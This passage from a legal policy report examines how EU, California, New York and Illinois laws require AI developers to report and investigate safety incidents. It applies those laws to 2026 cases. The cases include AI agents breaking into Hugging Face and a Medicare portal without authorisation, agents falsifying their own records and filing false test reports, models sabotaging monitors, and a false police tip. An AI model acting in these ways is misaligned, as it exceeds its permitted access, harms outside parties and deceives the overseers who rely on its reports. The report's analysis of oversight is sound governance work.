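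A second duty in the same article starts earlier. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, sale or use. A provider that saw its model sabotage a test and did not investigate why would struggle to show that it had assessed the source of the risk. No other AI law now in force comes as close to requiring developers to investigate a worrying evaluation result, but the duty is general and sets no deadline for following up a particular result.

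The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this exemption fits with a duty to assess risks from development. A company could reasonably argue that the Act does not cover a research model it never intends to sell, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The European Commission's voluntary *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes Article 55 more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers subject to that article, who can use it to demonstrate that they comply. A signatory must send a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days if it causes a death and 15 days if it causes other serious harm.

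Signatories also promise to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents, and their reports must include a root-cause analysis. They do not have to finish the analysis by the first deadline. They update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule largely answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection that early deadlines force developers to guess at causes.

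The Code also requires a signatory to update its case for accepting a model's risks if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case no longer holds, and it gives near misses as an example of such grounds. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with Article 55.

The clearest duties to investigate in the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes. Article 73 requires a further investigation after a serious incident. Before it informs the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. OpenAI's decision to lock away its main model after the July attack shows why such evidence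 needs protection.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a frontier model will not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful. The maker of a hiring tool will therefore have a more explicit duty to investigate than the maker of a model that can break into other companies' systems.

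### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
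- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

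The bill was broader before amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The commentary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* lists the condition of death or bodily injury among these late changes. A developer could therefore lose control of a model for a week, regain it before it hurt anyone, and have nothing to report under the third category.

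Only the fourth category does not depend on harm, and it excludes deception seen in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since deception is useful to know about but not an emergency when evaluators have given the model every reason to deceive them. A duty to report every such result would also penalise the companies that test hardest. But developers are most likely to discover deception in these tests, and the exclusion applies no matter how often the model deceives or how little anyone understands why.

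The exclusion applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and some of them falsified entries in their own records. California could argue that the exclusion does not cover the falsification, because ExploitGym was not designed to elicit deception. It would still have to show that the agents falsified the entries to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that doing so demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the falsified entries investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

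A report must give the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but need not.

SB 53 has two other provisions that can reveal evaluation results. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Neither provision requires the developer to explain an odd result.

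### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use California's definition of an incident almost word for word, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that their deadlines are 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

When the reporting deadline starts may matter more than its length. In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. In the other two states, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If staff have conclusive logs on a Monday but a committee takes three weeks to accept what they show, the New York report is due that Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee agreed, which would make the report due 36 days after that Monday.

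The New York rule stops a company from delaying a report by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. It does not prevent delay when nobody has opened the logs, because the company has not yet learned the facts.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a much wider trigger for reporting. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a duty to report events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That duty would probably have covered several of the 2026 incidents. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. OpenAI's agents left their first known stray file less than a month later.

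New York could extend the duties without a new law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services require further reports, including information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to ask developers what caused an incident and what they did to correct it. But the power covers reporting and publication, so a developer that had not investigated might be able to answer truthfully that it did not know the cause.

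The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, assesses the company's internal controls, and describes any material departure from the law's requirements on safety frameworks. The developer pays for the audit, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Incident reporting starts on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

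### When breaking a safety framework becomes unlawful

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that violates its framework can therefore be fined even if nobody is hurt, although only the attorney general can sue. Equivalent duties start in New York in 2027 and in Illinois in 2028.

This can create a duty to investigate where the rest of the law does not. If a company commits in its framework to investigate within a week every attempt to evade its monitoring, ignoring one is a violation. If it only promises to take such attempts seriously, the attorney general has very little to enforce. The law requires the framework to cover critical safety incidents, but the company chooses what, if anything, to promise about lesser warnings. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks in 2025, most included almost no commitments about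 unknown risks. The prospect of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

A company can also weaken a promise before having to keep it. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the state does not have to approve the change. A change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its general pledge to pause is therefore lawful if the company publishes it with a justification.

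Some companies have more than one policy. A court might decide, for example, that OpenAI must obey only its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the new laws, and not its *Preparedness Framework*. However, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

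In the EU, a signatory to the Code that ignored its own framework would find it harder to use the Code as proof that it complied with Article 55, though breaking a framework is not a separate offence.

### Reports by employees

SB 53 supports investigation most strongly through its whistleblower rules. A large developer must provide an internal channel where employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities present a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The developer must update the employee every month on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the employee has accused.

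The law does not specify how thorough the investigation must be. A company could comply with the monthly rule by saying only that it had looked into the matter and closed it. But the company has to put that answer in writing, and directors will see it. OpenAI employees reportedly complained to executives about weak monitoring, and a written report of this kind could have given them a way to reach the board. A quarterly summary would have been too slow for the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

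The protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Evaluators and safety researchers should usually qualify, while an engineer who keeps servers running might not. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report violations. Neither law is much help to an evaluator who has found something odd but cannot yet show that it is dangerous. For example, fourteen false reports by the hypothetical coding agent would not normally indicate a catastrophic risk.

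In retaliation cases, once an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois has adopted the same internal channel and monthly updates. New York's final law contains no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

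### Three cases

This table applies the laws to three kinds of warning, treating the New York and Illinois rules as if they had already started.

| Case | State laws | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages its monitor in a sealed test designed to provoke sabotage | No incident report, and no duty to investigate unless the framework creates one | No serious incident, but the provider must assess the risk and its source if the Act covers the model |
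| A model's false reports become more common during training, and nobody knows why | No report unless the deception subverts the developer's controls and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | A duty to assess the risk is arguable, but the exemption for development may apply |
| An agent breaks into another company's system and nobody is injured | A report only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes | A report if the harm is serious enough; signatories to the Code must then investigate the cause |

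Whether a developer must respond to a concerning result can depend on whether its published policy sets a threshold for that result. OpenAI's policy required a response when the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the policy's Critical level, and SB 53 can make such a policy enforceable. Apollo Research's finding that an early Claude Opus 4 snapshot schemed at high rates would not have triggered a required response in this way if Anthropic's framework set no limit on scheming.

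If a developer investigates a training anomaly and learns that it is a reportable incident, a reporting deadline starts, and the developer can be fined for missing it. The deadline usually doesn't start if the developer never investigates. The state laws therefore give developers a slight incentive not to investigate, although a developer may still be liable under ordinary negligence law if harm follows.

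Most of the real incidents of 2026 were of the third kind. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, and no evidence shows that the damage came near $1 billion. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says Anthropic told the US State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that an Anthropic model also sent a false homicide tip to law enforcement in Philadelphia. On these facts, none of the three events clearly meets California's definition.

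These laws also do not generally require a developer to tell the victim of an incident. Reports under state laws go to public authorities, which keep them out of public records. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems and the company does not notice, the developer could comply with SB 53 without warning the company, though data breach laws may apply.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

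A 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day limit would have applied only if the access counted as a critical safety incident, and access to a portal does not count by itself. If the access did count and OpenAI learned of it in August, the 72-hour deadline would have passed by 3 September at the latest. OpenAI would have met the 15-day limit only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August.

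OpenAI also took at least a month to discover the access. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten this kind of delay, because the deadline starts running only when the developer knows about the problem. One OpenAI team had already seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, so a duty to search for similar cases after the first sign of trouble might have led to an earlier discovery.

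### Official inquiries

In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *Scoop*, and the agency confirmed them to CBS News on 15 October (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also reportedly plans to question senior executives and subpoena other AI companies.

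These subpoenas could obtain records that METR and Redwood Research could only request. But the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, and no consumers used the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The agency may therefore learn more about what OpenAI told its customers than about why its agents behaved as they did. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

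State attorneys general have brought two cases. Eight sued OpenAI in mid-October for alleged breaches of consumer-protection law, but that case appears to concern young users and mental health. California's suit of 16 November is about the attack on Hugging Face, and no court has ruled on its claims. California seeks an injunction and abatement as well as fines. When a developer fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, SB 53 provides only for fines, so the suit presumably relies at least partly on other laws.

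Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A congressional inquiry can publish evidence and lead to legislation, but it cannot fine a company.

The European Commission can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and can fine them for giving incomplete or misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model itself. A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

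### The White House accord and federal plans

On 29 September, the Trump administration and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they are voluntary, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) notes. A board committee could help warnings reach directors, and an auditor might notice when a company fails to follow up on one, but a signatory that has neither does not have to pay a fine.

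The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. If a company advertised that it was keeping these commitments while ignoring them, the FTC could argue that the company was deceiving its customers.

In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told AI companies that reporting and fixing incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. Its message was that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But UA.News points out that the reports of this demand mention no penalty and no way to monitor compliance. Clayton said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, so the demand does not appear to have created a legal duty.

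The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to make recommendations. Its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would cover considerably more than California's, because an attempt to bypass a safeguard could count even if it failed. It would still only require developers to notify the government, unless the final proposal also required them to find the cause.

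All three states can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

### A public investigator

The federal investigator that Fortune called for would need legal powers to get what METR asked developers to provide voluntarily, including training records, working copies of the models and interviews with staff. It would also need to decide for itself what to investigate.

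In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed some of these powers in a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*. It would make developers take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and provide material such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill is mainly about testing models before release, but the same access would let officials examine why a model had failed.

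An investigator with these powers could also create a security risk, because copies of model weights in a government office would be a valuable target for thieves. It could reduce that risk by working on the developer's own computers, which Illinois lets developers require auditors to do. A small agency might struggle to hire people who understood the systems. A public body could investigate only a few major incidents a year, so developers would have to investigate most warnings themselves.

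### Arguments over mandatory investigation

The best argument for a legal duty to investigate is that incident reports do little to prevent a repeat if they don't explain the cause. An authority that receives ten short descriptions of escaped agents cannot tell whether the agents share a fault in training. The developers could find out, but each has a reason to spend as little on investigating as its rivals do. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce this competitive pressure, which Anthropic cited when it gave up its general promise to pause.

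A duty to investigate would also have to include a duty to keep evidence. SB 53 requires developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of documents they publish, but not the transcripts of an incident. A company could report an attack on time and later delete the records that explained it, unless another law or a pending lawsuit required it to keep them.

If every bad result creates legal work, developers may test less, since the easiest way to avoid worrying results is to skip difficult tests. Lawmakers could limit this risk by requiring a minimum set of tests and by penalising developers for failing to investigate a bad result, but never for the result itself.

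Another objection is that the science is too immature for a rule about the causes of concerning results. A law that required developers to identify a single root cause would encourage them to submit a tidy explanation whether or not it was true. That is a reason to require instead a record of what they tested and ruled out, which they can provide honestly even if the cause remains unknown.

Companies also fear that their findings will become evidence against them. The three state laws keep incident reports out of public records, but they do not stop someone who sues from demanding the underlying documents. Some protection for the investigation itself, like the limits on using accident reports in aviation lawsuits, might encourage franker answers. That protection would also make victims' cases harder to prove, so it should not cover the logs and other original records.

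Clayton wants the government to stay informed without holding developers back. A broad duty could slow them down, but a narrow one would slow them much less. For example, a law could require a written assessment within seven days only when a model gets past a restriction its developer has set, even if this happens in a test and harms nobody. The law could exclude tests in which evaluators deliberately invite the model to break the restriction. Such a rule would cover what OpenAI's team saw in late May, but not the coding agent's false test reports, because the agent did not get past a restriction.
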